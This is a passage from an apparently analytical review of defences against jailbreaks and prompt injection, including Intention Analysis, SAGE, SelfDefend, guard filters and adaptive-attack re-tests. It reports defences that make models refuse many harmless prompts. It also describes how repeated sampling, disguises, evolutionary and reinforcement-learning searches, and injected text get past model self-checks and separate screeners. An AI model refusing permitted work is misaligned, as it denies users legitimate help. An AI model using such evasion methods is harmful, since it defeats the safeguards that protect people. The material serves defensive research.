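Zhang and colleagues tested whether the defence depends on a correct analysis. On DAN prompts, they replaced the model's stated intentions with either a meaningless placeholder or random tokens. Even when they replaced every intention, the attack success rate stayed below 10%. Vicuna-7B's rate on these prompts was 48.4% with no defence and 3.42% with real analyses. For a model with those figures, a rate below 10% would mean that at least 85% of the reduction remains without any analysis. Correct intentions lowered the rate further, so the content of the analysis provides some of the protection, but most of it comes from elsewhere.

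The team attributes much of the effect to the format. They compare it to a known result that worked examples with wrong labels help language models almost as much as examples with right ones. After the replacement, the conversation still contains an instruction to think about safety, a turn in which the assistant stayed out of the role-play, and a closing instruction to respect its restrictions. Together, these could serve as a strong reminder even if the model never judges the request.

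An ordinary reminder is much weaker. Self-Reminder left Vicuna-7B at 45.3% on the DAN prompts. The difference may come from the order of the text, because the last thing the model reads in Intention Analysis is a safety instruction rather than the attacker's words. It may also come from the extra turn. If an agreeable opening leads to more agreement, as Phute and colleagues suggested, an earlier turn in the assistant's normal voice could have the opposite effect. The team tested two other wordings of the instructions, which gave rates between 0.88% and 5.81% on SAP200 across three models, and concluded that the benefit came from the intention analysis itself. But those versions also had two stages. A better control would keep the two turns and the safety wording but give the model an unrelated task in the first turn.

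Zhang and colleagues also measured attention scores in Vicuna-13B, which are the weights a language model uses to combine information from earlier tokens when it computes each new one. With no defence, the model gave a lot of attention to the jailbreak wording around the request. Intention Analysis reduced this in both stages and across all layers, and increased attention to what the user was asking for. The team concludes that the defence works by suppressing the model's tendency to follow the jailbreak. This is plausible but hard to confirm from attention scores, because they add up to one, so any added text takes some attention away from the rest. The result is also equally consistent with the defence acting as a safety reminder or as a check on the request, since a model can pay less attention to a jailbreak without having judged the request to be harmful.

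Refusals of harmless requests can also help show whether intention analysis merely reminds a model to be cautious or improves its judgement of harm. A reminder should increase refusals of all requests, while better judgement should increase refusals only of harmful ones. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they would comply with or refuse harmful and harmless queries, and measured the probability of refusal with and without each defence. Safety reminders raised that probability for both kinds of query, an effect they call a safety shift. Defences that rewrite or add to the query, among which they include intention analysis, tended to widen the gap between the two kinds, which they call harmfulness discrimination.

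When Long and colleagues looked at actual answers, however, adding an extracted intention to the query had very little effect. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, which accepts images as well as text. On one set of harmful queries, adding the intention raised the refusal rate from 6% to 7% for the smaller model and from 10% to 11% for the larger. On a second set, the rate rose from 14% to 20% for the smaller model and fell from 30% to 26% for the larger. This is what one would expect if the statement of intention contributes little by itself, but the result may not carry over to text-only models, because some of the harm in these queries is in the image.

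The full two-stage defence also makes models refuse many more harmless requests. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 250 prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8% of them, at least in part, with no defence, 22% with Self-Reminder and 32.4% with Intention Analysis. For Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 2.4%, 4.8% and 23.2%. If Intention Analysis only made models better at spotting harm, they would not refuse so many more harmless prompts.

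The original paper did not detect this because it measured helpfulness with general questions and exams. Even in those tests, the defence lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's win rate against a reference model from 78.8% to 69.6%, though other models lost less and Vicuna-13B gained slightly.

### Giving the analysis to another model

Having a different model write the analysis is a direct way to look for the effect of shared weights. Zhang and colleagues did this with Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and it changed little. When Vicuna-7B answered, 2.89% of DAN prompts succeeded with its own analysis and 1.93% with Vicuna-13B's. When Vicuna-13B answered, 0.64% succeeded with its own analysis and 1.25% with Vicuna-7B's. On SAP200, each model did better with its own analysis by less than one percentage point, although an independent analysis should have helped.

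The swap can't show whether a more independent analyst helps. The two models are fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B and Llama-13B, trained on the same 70,000 conversations, so they may misread the same prompts. The team also ran the swap to test whether a larger analyst would help, not a more independent one. Even random tokens kept the rate on DAN prompts below 10%, so changing the analyst could make little difference there.

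Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini to write better intention analyses. They then gave these analyses to the ordinary versions of all three models, along with attack prompts that had already worked on each. Far fewer attacks succeeded on Llama, and almost none on GPT-4.1-mini, but Qwen improved much less. They suggest this is because Qwen's original safety training was weaker. A supplied analysis therefore seems to help only to the extent that the target model tends to act on it.

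The drop for the other two models is harder to interpret. The attackers had found those prompts by searching for wordings that worked without any added text, so some might have stopped working if almost any text were added. Comparing the analysis with irrelevant text would show how much of the drop came from the analysis.

### Stronger attacks on newer models

Most of the attacks in the original tests were static. The DAN, SAP200 and DeepInception prompts already existed. For GCG, Zhang and colleagues searched for 500 steps on undefended copies of Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, then used the best result against every model and defence. They explain that AutoDAN needs the model's weights, but they don't say whether its search ran against the undefended model or the defended one. This matters because AutoDAN was the most successful attack against the defended Vicuna models.

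Yeo and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests using two automated attacks that receive feedback from the defended model. In PAIR, another language model reads the target's replies and rewrites the prompt. They allowed up to 45 tries per request. Adaptive Attack starts from a template that already works well and adjusts a short piece of added text over up to 1,000 steps. They counted a request as broken if any try got the highest harmfulness score from the judge, GPT-4.1. The table gives the percentage of requests broken.

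| Target model | Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88 | 48 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive Attack | 90 | 82 | 17 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99 | 97 | 89 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive Attack | 99 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98 | 74 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive Attack | 63 | 36 | 48 |

The defence still helps on Llama but does little to stop the attacks on Qwen. The tests on GPT-4.1-mini used the one-pass version to save money, so they may understate how well the two-stage version would work. DeepInception, the fixed template from the original tests, failed completely against Intention Analysis on all three models, so a new test with only that attack would have made the defence look perfect. In the failures that Yeo and colleagues examined, the analysis often missed the hidden harm, and the model then answered in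 the tone the attacker wanted. Neither attack was designed to fool the analysis, so an attack designed to do so might succeed more often.

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the one-pass and two-pass versions on newer models, using six attacks with 300 test cases for each. The average attack success rate was 12.4% with one pass and 5.9% with two on Llama-3.1-8B, and 16.6% and 8.8% on Qwen-2.5-14B. Two passes did better on every attack, but the comparison has the same flaw as the original one, because the one-pass instruction still lets the model skip writing the analysis.

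In one unusual reported failure, the model began its analysis by correctly stating the purpose of the request, then drifted into the role that the attacker had set up and wrote the harmful text in the analysis itself. It still refused in the second stage, although the defence relies on a sound analysis to make the answer safe. A developer who hid the first stage from the user would have been safe in this case, but one who displayed or stored the analysis would not. The case also shows that two generations from the same weights can behave differently even when both have the attacker's text in their input.

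In the tests by Mia and colleagues, nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 34% of the time on average with no defence, 17.78% with a self-evaluation check, 6.44% with Self-Reminder and 4.22% with Intention Analysis. They tested each attack on only 50 requests, so one request changes an attack's success rate by two points. Intention Analysis had a slightly lower average than Self-Reminder, but it refused harmless questions more often. With Intention Analysis, five of the nine attacks never succeeded, and the two most successful each worked 16% of the time.

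These three studies ran PAIR against Llama-3.1-8B with Intention Analysis in place. PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests for Mia and colleagues, 5% for Chen and colleagues with two passes, and 32% for Yeo and colleagues. The studies used different requests and judges, but differences in the attack's strength probably explain much of the gap. Yeo and colleagues used a stronger model to rewrite prompts than PAIR's designers had, and their version succeeded on 88% of requests against the undefended model, compared with 22% for Mia and colleagues.

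## SAGE, a self-check tested against repeated attempts

Intention Analysis has the model state a request's purpose but leaves the response up to the model. SAGE, designed by Ding and colleagues, adds an explicit rule that a harmful verdict must lead to a refusal. It did extremely well in its designers' tests, which gave the attacker one try per prompt, but a later team allowed a hundred.

### How SAGE works

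SAGE puts an instruction in front of the user's request. The instruction tells the model to look for harmful content, stated or implied, and for attempts to make it ignore its guidelines. It also tells the model to break a complicated request into parts, in case part of a harmless-looking task is harmful. If the model finds anything harmful, it must refuse with a set opening and give a reason. Otherwise, it must help.

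The model writes the analysis, the verdict and the answer in one reply, so SAGE is a fused check. As with Intention Analysis, no software acts on the verdict.

Ding and colleagues report that SAGE stopped 99% of attacks on average across six models, though the figure for Gemma-2 was about 95%. They tested the three closed models against only two kinds of attack. More importantly, they ran every model at temperature zero, so they did not test whether an attacker could get a different reply by asking again.

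### A hundred attempts at each request

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the designers of Intention Analysis, tested SAGE against that kind of persistence in *Borrowed Strength*. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful tasks, known as behaviours, from the public benchmark HarmBench, with the target models at temperature 1. The attacker saw only the replies. GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply carried out the task.

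The team started from two published attacks. One puts the request into a fixed disguise. The other randomly changes characters in the request on each attempt until one succeeds. With no defence, 100 attempts with the disguise succeeded on 92% to 97% of behaviours, depending on the model, and 100 attempts with random changes succeeded on 62% to 95%. The combined attack repeats the same disguised text 100 times without the random changes, so the attempts differ only because the model samples its reply.

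The team's measure of success within $N$ attempts can be written as

$$S(N) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \frac{\binom{M-s_b}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of behaviours, $M$ is the number of attempts at each one, and $s_b$ is the number of successful attempts at behaviour $b$. The fraction inside the sum is the chance that $N$ attempts picked at random from the $M$ are all failures. For example, a behaviour with 4 successes in 100 attempts has a 35% chance of being broken within 10. When $N$ is 1, the formula gives the average success rate over all attempts. When $N$ and $M$ are both 100, it gives the share of behaviours that were broken at least once.

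The table shows the percentage of behaviours broken with SAGE in place. The last column counts only behaviours for which at least one answer was concrete enough to act on.

| Target model | Disguise, 1 attempt | Random changes, 100 attempts | Disguise, 100 attempts | Disguise, 100 attempts, actionable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7 | 3 | 67 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8 | 0 | 22 | 8 |
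| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2 | 2 | 22 | 6 |

On the three smaller models, the combined attack broke 9 to 75 times as many behaviours as its two parts added together. That comparison overstates the benefit of combining them a little, because the disguise got one attempt on its own and a hundred in the combined attack. An attack that works one time in twenty should do much better with a hundred tries. The result is still bad for SAGE, because retrying takes almost no effort and a test with one attempt per prompt can't detect the problem.

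GPT-5-mini graded the severity of each successful answer on three levels, and counted an answer as actionable if it gave specific materials, quantities or an ordered procedure for the task. On Llama-3.1-8B, 53% of the successes were at the lowest level, where the answer only restated the task or filled the format with placeholders. The share of actionable answers was similar with and without SAGE on the three models with enough successes to compare, so the weak answers probably come from the disguise rather than from SAGE.

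The figures also varied between runs. A second run with a different random seed gave 69% instead of 67% on Llama-3.1-8B, but 8% instead of 15% on Gemma. The team then fixed a bug in the software that built the disguise. In the corrected tests, SAGE lost 59 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, 25 on Llama-3.3-70B, 17 on Qwen and 12 on Gemma.

### Protection that depends on the target's willingness to refuse

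The disguise worked about equally well on all four undefended models, so something else must explain why SAGE protected Gemma so much better than Llama-3.1-8B. In the corrected tests, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each model opened its reply with a refusal. With SAGE, Llama-3.1-8B refused this way 33.3% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B 69.5%, and Qwen and Gemma 97.3% each. Without SAGE, no model did so more than 1.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B often wrote the requested analysis at length, as if it were an assignment, but did not go on to refuse.

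The team calls this "borrowed strength" because SAGE has no detector of its own and depends entirely on how readily the model acts on its own verdict. The order of the four models is consistent with this explanation. But a model that refuses more often will almost automatically be broken less often, so the refusal rate measures nearly the same thing as the result.

A more informative test changed only SAGE's instruction. One version removed the analysis and asked only for a verdict. The other kept the analysis but required an explicit verdict at the end, an apparent fix for a model that analyses without deciding. The team predicted that both changes would strengthen SAGE, but both weakened it on all four models. In this round, which used the uncorrected disguise, Qwen lost 22 behaviours with the original instruction, 67 with the verdict alone and 86 with the analysis and a required verdict.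 Gemma lost 8, 64 and 37 respectively.

The same model can therefore screen the same request well or poorly depending on a few lines of instruction. Ding and colleagues conclude that SAGE works best when it lets the model reach its verdict in its own way. The results for these two variants fit that conclusion, but two variants are not many, and they may simply have found a good wording.

The gap between recognising harm and acting on it also appears in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes reasoning models that recognise a harmful intention early on and then override that judgement. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun et al., 2025) tries to close the gap by training a model to answer in line with its own judgements of harm. Such training might help with the problem seen in Llama-3.1-8B, but it would not remove the randomness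 of sampling.

### Fixed and sampled verdicts

In the corrected tests on Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped far more attempts than the guard model Llama Guard 3 did, but it lost slightly more behaviours. Llama Guard 3 checks each request first and returns a standard refusal if it classifies the request as harmful. An attempt counts as stopped whenever it produced no harmful answer, including when Gemma itself refused.

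| | SAGE | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts stopped | 99.77% | 95.56% |
| Harmful answers in 10,000 attempts | 23 | 444 |
| Behaviours broken if all attempts were alike | 21 | 99 |
| Behaviours actually broken | 12 | 10 |
| Harmful answers per broken behaviour | 2 | 44 |

The third row gives the expected share of behaviours broken within 100 attempts if every attempt at every behaviour has the same independent chance of success, $\theta$. That share is $1-(1-\theta)^{100}$. For SAGE, $\theta$ is 0.0023 and the result is 20.6%. (Rounding the stop rate to 99.8% first gives 18%.) For the guard, $\theta$ is 0.0444 and the result is 98.9%, about ten times the share actually broken.

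The prediction fails because some behaviours are easier to break than others. If each attempt at behaviour $b$ succeeds with probability $\theta_b$, the expected share of behaviours broken within 100 attempts is the average of $1-(1-\theta_b)^{100}$ over all behaviours. This function rises steeply and then flattens, so the expected share is always lower when the probabilities are uneven than when they are equal with the same average. A behaviour that is broken on half its attempts raises the average success rate a lot but adds only one behaviour to the share broken.

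If a guard always gives the same verdict on the same request, the attacker's chances of success are as uneven as possible across requests. Suppose an undefended model gives a harmful answer half the time, and a guard always passes 9 of the 100 disguised requests and always blocks the other 91. The attacker succeeds on 4.5% of attempts but can never break more than 9 behaviours. If the guard instead passes each request at random with a 9% chance on every attempt, the attacker still succeeds on 4.5% of attempts, but breaks about 99 behaviours after 100 attempts on each.

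Llama Guard 3 came close to the first case. When it protected Llama-3.1-8B, it let through all 100 copies of the disguised text for 10 behaviours, none for 86, and some for the other 4. When it protected Gemma, it gave little protection on the behaviours where it failed. On average, 44% of attempts at those behaviours produced a harmful answer, compared with 52% across all behaviours with no defence.

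SAGE on Gemma looks more like the second case, because its 23 harmful answers were spread thinly over 12 behaviours. The other models are less clear-cut. In the main tests, SAGE let through an average of 7 harmful answers per broken behaviour on Llama-3.1-8B, 8 on Qwen and 14 on Llama-3.3-70B. If harmful answers had been equally likely for every behaviour, 83 behaviours would have been broken on Qwen, but only 22 were. Most behaviours produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts on Qwen, so a model can reach the same verdict every time on many requests even when it samples that verdict afresh.

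These uneven chances also make it hard to predict the success rate over more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from a few attempts to many by drawing each request's chance of success from a Beta distribution. Zhang and colleagues fitted an adapted version to their data. It predicted a 55% success rate for Llama-3.1-8B at 100 attempts, but they had measured 67%, so they drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts.

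A fixed verdict does not protect against an attacker who changes the text. With random changes, only 2.6% of attempts got past Llama Guard 3, compared with 13.2% for the disguise. But each changed text got a new verdict, and at least one attempt got through for 53 behaviours, compared with 14 for the disguise. The target model then refused most of the attempts that got through. On Llama-3.1-8B, random changes succeeded on 16 behaviours and the disguise on 13, a difference too small to mean much.

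### Removing the sampling, and changing the screener

If SAGE is weak because it samples a new verdict on each attempt, turning off sampling should help it more than it helps a defence with a fixed verdict. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with several defences at temperature zero.

One of them was SelfDefend (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), in which a second model, called the shadow, reads the request while the target is answering it. Software holds back the target's answer until the shadow reports that it has found no harm. The shadow can be another copy of the target, but Zhang and colleagues used one fixed shadow for every target. They also tested Self Defense, in which the target judges its own finished answer in a separate call.

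The table gives the number of behaviours broken out of 100, first at temperature 1 and then at temperature zero.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 95 → 81 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 | 25 → 14 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 |
| Self Defense | 88 → 43 | – | 97 → 77 | 58 → 31 |
| SelfDefend, fixed shadow | 21 → 13 | 18 → 15 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 |
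| Llama Guard 3 | 9 → 6 | – | 9 → 7 | 10 → 9 |

Removing sampling also hurts an attacker who faces no defence, because the target's answers stop varying too. The team therefore subtracted the percentage fall with no defence from the fall with each defence. For SAGE, this left 59 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 29 on Llama-3.3-70B, 82 on Qwen and 76 on Gemma. For the fixed shadow, it left 25, 2, 8 and −5 on the same models. The uncertainty is large, especially for the 70B model, but SAGE's figure was higher on all four.

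Zhang and colleagues describe SAGE and the fixed shadow as putting the same question to different language models, and they attribute SAGE's weakness to its reliance on the target. The data also support a second explanation, that sampling the verdict gives a persistent attacker extra chances. Because SAGE fuses the verdict with the answer, a developer who wants varied answers has to accept varied verdicts. A separate call lets the developer keep the verdict constant while the answers vary. By the same reasoning, a separate check that sampled its verdict at temperature 1 would probably let attacks through much as SAGE does.

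The comparison can't show that the choice of model caused the result, because SAGE and the fixed shadow also differ in whether the verdict is fused with the answer and whether it is sampled. Either difference could have contributed.

At temperature 1, SAGE lost fewer behaviours than the fixed shadow on Qwen and Gemma, so fusing was not always worse. SAGE also lost far fewer than Self Defense on every model where the team ran both. Self Defense is a separate check by the same weights, so separation alone did not produce a good defence. One reason may be that Self Defense reads the target's answer, which changes from one attempt to the next, so even a deterministic check has a new text to judge each time.

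Another comparison seems directly relevant to shared weights. In an earlier round, when the target screened its own answers, it blocked 56.4% of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, 18.8% on Qwen and 73.7% on Gemma. The fixed shadow, a separate screener, blocked 82.0%, 81.6% and 81.4% on the same models. Zhang and colleagues take this steady rate as evidence that a separate screener's performance does not depend on the target.

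The shadow's block rate would be steady in any case, because the shadow screened the same 100 disguised requests whichever model it protected. The rate would have been just as steady if the shadow had been a copy of Qwen, even when it protected Qwen itself. In the self-screening tests, by contrast, both the judge and the answers changed from model to model.

Qwen refused 97.3% of disguised requests under SAGE but blocked only 18.8% of attempts when it judged its own answers. The answers it let through were nearly as likely to be harmful as its undefended answers (46% compared with 50%). Because the same model did well at one self-check and poorly at the other, sharing weights with the target can't by itself explain both results.

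### The same weights in a separate, fixed call

None of these conditions has the target's own weights judge the request in a separate call with a fixed verdict. That condition would help to separate the effect of fusing from the effect of sharing weights. In the original SelfDefend study, Wang and colleagues did test it on two older models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each screen the requests sent to it, with every call at temperature zero. They tried one prompt that asked the shadow to point out any harmful part of the request, and another that asked it to state the request's intention first and then judge that intention.

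The paper reports how many prompts got past the target alone, the shadow alone and both together for ten sets of attacks, so we can check whether the two fail together. The table gives averages over the ten sets, in percent. The independence column is the product of the two miss rates, calculated within each set before averaging so that differences between sets do not look like a link between the target's misses and the shadow's. The last column gives the joint rate if the misses overlapped as much as possible.

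| Model and question | Target misses | Check misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, harmful part | 65.5 | 88.3 | 59.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| GPT-3.5, intention | 65.5 | 32.3 | 23.6 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4, harmful part | 31.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4, intention | 31.5 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 12.5 |

GPT-3.5 and its check failed almost independently, although they had the same weights and read the same request. This is good evidence that a prompt can fool a model without fooling its check. GPT-4's failures overlapped more with those of its check, about halfway between independence and the maximum possible overlap. In the PAIR set, 11 of 100 prompts got past GPT-4's check when it looked for a harmful part. Ten of those also got past GPT-4 itself, compared with about four expected if the failures were independent.

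The check could still miss many attacks even though its failures were largely independent. GPT-3.5 missed 88% of attacks when it looked for a harmful part and 32% when it stated the intention first, while GPT-4 did better with the simpler question. For GPT-3.5, the choice of question affected the results far more than the small overlap in failures did.

GPT-4's overlap may not be due to shared weights, because some prompts may simply be harder than others. In another test from the same study, which allows a rough comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b as a shadow and used it to protect several targets. With the intention question, the shadow's overlap with Mistral-7B was about a sixth of the way from independence to the maximum, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5, about half for Llama-2-7b-chat and about 60% for GPT-4. If shared pretraining were the main cause, the overlap should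 have been highest for Llama-2-7b-chat, which comes from the same pretraining run as the shadow.

However, the shadow model was trained on GPT-4's verdicts on about 39,000 prompts, so it may miss some of the same attacks that GPT-4 misses. The attack prompts also differed between targets, and most sets contained only 100. The comparison is too rough to rule out an effect of shared weights, but it shows no sign of a large one.

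Wang and colleagues' scoring was also crude. For nine of the ten sets, they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, whether or not it was useful. The attacks were not designed to evade the shadow. And because they tried each prompt only once, the study doesn't show how well the pair would withstand 100 attempts.

### How far the results reach

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all well behind the leading models of 2026. A stronger model might refuse more consistently under SAGE, or detect the disguised requests without it. The 70B model's results give little reason to expect that size alone would help, since SAGE failed on more behaviours with it than with Gemma and, in the corrected tests, than with Qwen.

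The success counts also depend on one judge, GPT-5-mini. Its verdicts matched those of one of the researchers only moderately well on 100 answers (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and none of those answers came from the four targets. When the team rescored the main tests with another model, WildGuard, the share of behaviours broken under SAGE went from 67% to 72% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 22% to 12% on Qwen and from 15% to 25% on Gemma. SAGE fails on Llama-3.1-8B under either judge, but the order of Qwen and Gemma reverses.

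The most important gap is that the team did not measure how often any of these defences refuses harmless requests. A checker that blocked everything written in the style of the disguise would have done very well in these tests, but it would also have refused ordinary requests in that style. Ding and colleagues tested whether SAGE kept models helpful in general, but not on harmless requests that look dangerous, the kind that Intention Analysis often refused. Wang and colleagues tested SelfDefend on 805 ordinary prompts, of which GPT-4 answered 97.3% without the shadow and 94.6% with the better of its two checks. Those prompts were not chosen to look suspicious, so the drop could be larger on borderline requests.

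## Attacks aimed at the checking stage itself

The attacks that got past SAGE combined a disguise with many retries, and they would have been much the same against any other defence. An attacker who knows that a system checks its inputs can also design an attack to defeat the check. When researchers design attacks this way, defences that looked nearly perfect in earlier tests usually fail.

### Slipping past a checker and misleading it

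A checker that is working as intended can pass a harmful request because the text shows too little sign of harm. A request can also pass because its text changes how the checker judges it. The second is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the text to be checked as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing guarantees that it treats the text only as material to examine. Words in the request can therefore act as instructions to the checker, which may then pass something it would otherwise have flagged.

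This is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it should treat as data. The term usually refers to attacks on agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email. An attacker plants text in a web page or message, and the agent follows it instead of the user's instructions. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker.

McCauley and Schulz found that a judge in OpenAI's Guardrails, at its default settings, flagged a jailbreak with 95% confidence but passed a reworked version. The reworked version also got a harmful answer from the responding model. McCauley and Schulz work for HiddenLayer, which sells security products, and their article includes no reply from OpenAI.

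Training a checker to recognise harm better helps it catch requests it would otherwise miss, but may do little if an attacker can mislead it even when it recognises the harm. A small classifier that outputs only a score doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker has to search for text that it happens to score as harmless. Guard models fine-tuned from chat models fall between such a classifier and a checker that follows instructions, since some of them occasionally answer a prompt instead of classifying it.

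Self-checks are exposed to both problems, because a model that answers users has to be good at following instructions in their text. In SAGE and Intention Analysis, the attacker's words appear next to the instruction to check them. A check that reads only the finished answer is less exposed, although an attacker can try to get the target model to write an answer that attacks the check.

### Twelve defences tested again

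*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom had earlier broken defences for image classifiers. The team argues that language-model defences were being tested less well than image-classifier defences had been a decade before, because most designers used a fixed set of old attacks or ran a general-purpose search without adapting it to the defence.

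All of their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and uses them to propose more. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient search uses the target's weights to choose which words to change. The team found such searches unreliable and used one against only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model proposes the texts, and training adjusts its weights towards whatever scores well.
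- In an evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the defended system for each scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with 20,000 dollars in prizes.

The table shows the best result that automated attacks achieved against each defence. In most rows, this result is the share of requests or scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

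| Type | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Protect AI | 90% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
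| | MELON | 95% |

The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's reported rate, for example, was 2% on the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a public test for agents. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025).

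These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and chose the attack they expected to work best on each. They tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, where the attacker's text has to change what a system does but doesn't have to draw out dangerous knowledge.

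Data Sentinel tries to detect attacks by using the fact that text can mislead a language model. A detector model has to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under examination. If the detector fails, the system treats this as a sign that the text has taken control of it, and rejects the text. To get past this check, an attacker needs text that redirects the target model but still lets the detector repeat the word. The reinforcement learning attack found such text, and the target then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

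### What the filters stopped

The four filters come closest to the separate checks that people often recommend in place of self-checks. Three are small classifiers made by fine-tuning a model called BERT on examples of attacks and harmless text. The fourth, Model Armor, is a Google product whose design is not public. MELON is a useful comparison because it relies on the target's own weights. It runs the target a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the model takes the same actions, MELON raises an alarm, because those actions can't have come from the user's request.

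The table shows Nasr and colleagues' results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target. The attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score. The static attack is a single ready-made template. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Evolutionary search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
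| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard gave the best protection, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks, but it stopped almost no attacks. The team doubts that the filters would keep their small gains in robustness if developers tuned them to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

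Separate weights gave no clear advantage here. MELON did about as well as three of the four filters against the search and better than those three against the static attack. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate weights, because MELON also differs from the filters in what it looks for, and its results depended on what the attacker knew about it. With Llama-3.3-70B as the target, 76% of attacks succeeded when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Still, an attacker who gets feedback from both the target and the check can search for text that works against both, whether or not they share weights.

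Most of the successful texts seem to have passed the filters without misleading them. According to the team, many were not obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user's instructions. A filter that reads such text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of ordinary text. The target model also receives the user's request, so a self-check has information that such a filter lacks.

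The team also tested two defences together. It ran each filter with both Llama-3.3-70B and MetaSecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist prompt injection. The table gives the search's success rate, followed by the median number of queries.

| Filter | Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 14 queries | 96%, 37 queries |
| PromptGuard | 99%, 22 queries | 95%, 53.5 queries |
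| Protect AI | 94%, 22 queries | 94%, 61 queries |
| Model Armor | 82%, 22 queries | 82%, 70 queries |
| PIGuard | 61%, 45 queries | 64%, 93 queries |

Adding the trained model to a filter roughly doubled or tripled the number of queries the search needed but hardly changed how often it succeeded within the limit of 800. The three-point difference for PIGuard is only about two of the 80 scenarios. With a limit of 50 queries, the second layer would have looked like a considerable improvement because it slowed the attacker down.

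People were better attackers than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The best individual among those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. The competition's success rates per submission are less useful. For five of six models, a larger share of submissions worked with the PromptGuard filter than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% worked with the filter and 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks text can't help an attacker, so these differences probably reflect who took part and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked.

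Nasr and colleagues still consider filters "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy" because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The static column supports this for PIGuard, which cut the template's success rate from 30% to zero, but not for PromptGuard or Model Armor. The tested filters are small or general-purpose products, so the results don't show how well a large classifier trained for one kind of harm would do.

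### Safety reasoning trained into the model

SAGE and Intention Analysis add an instruction to analyse the request. Developers train newer models to do this without such an instruction. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to consider its safety rules there, which makes the reasoning a fused check.

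The training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in front of a set of prompts and have a model write reasoning and answers that refer to the rules. A second model that can see the rules filters out poor examples. Then delete the rules from the prompts.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples. Because the rules are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn their content as well as how to reason about them.
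4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model with access to the rules scores the answers.

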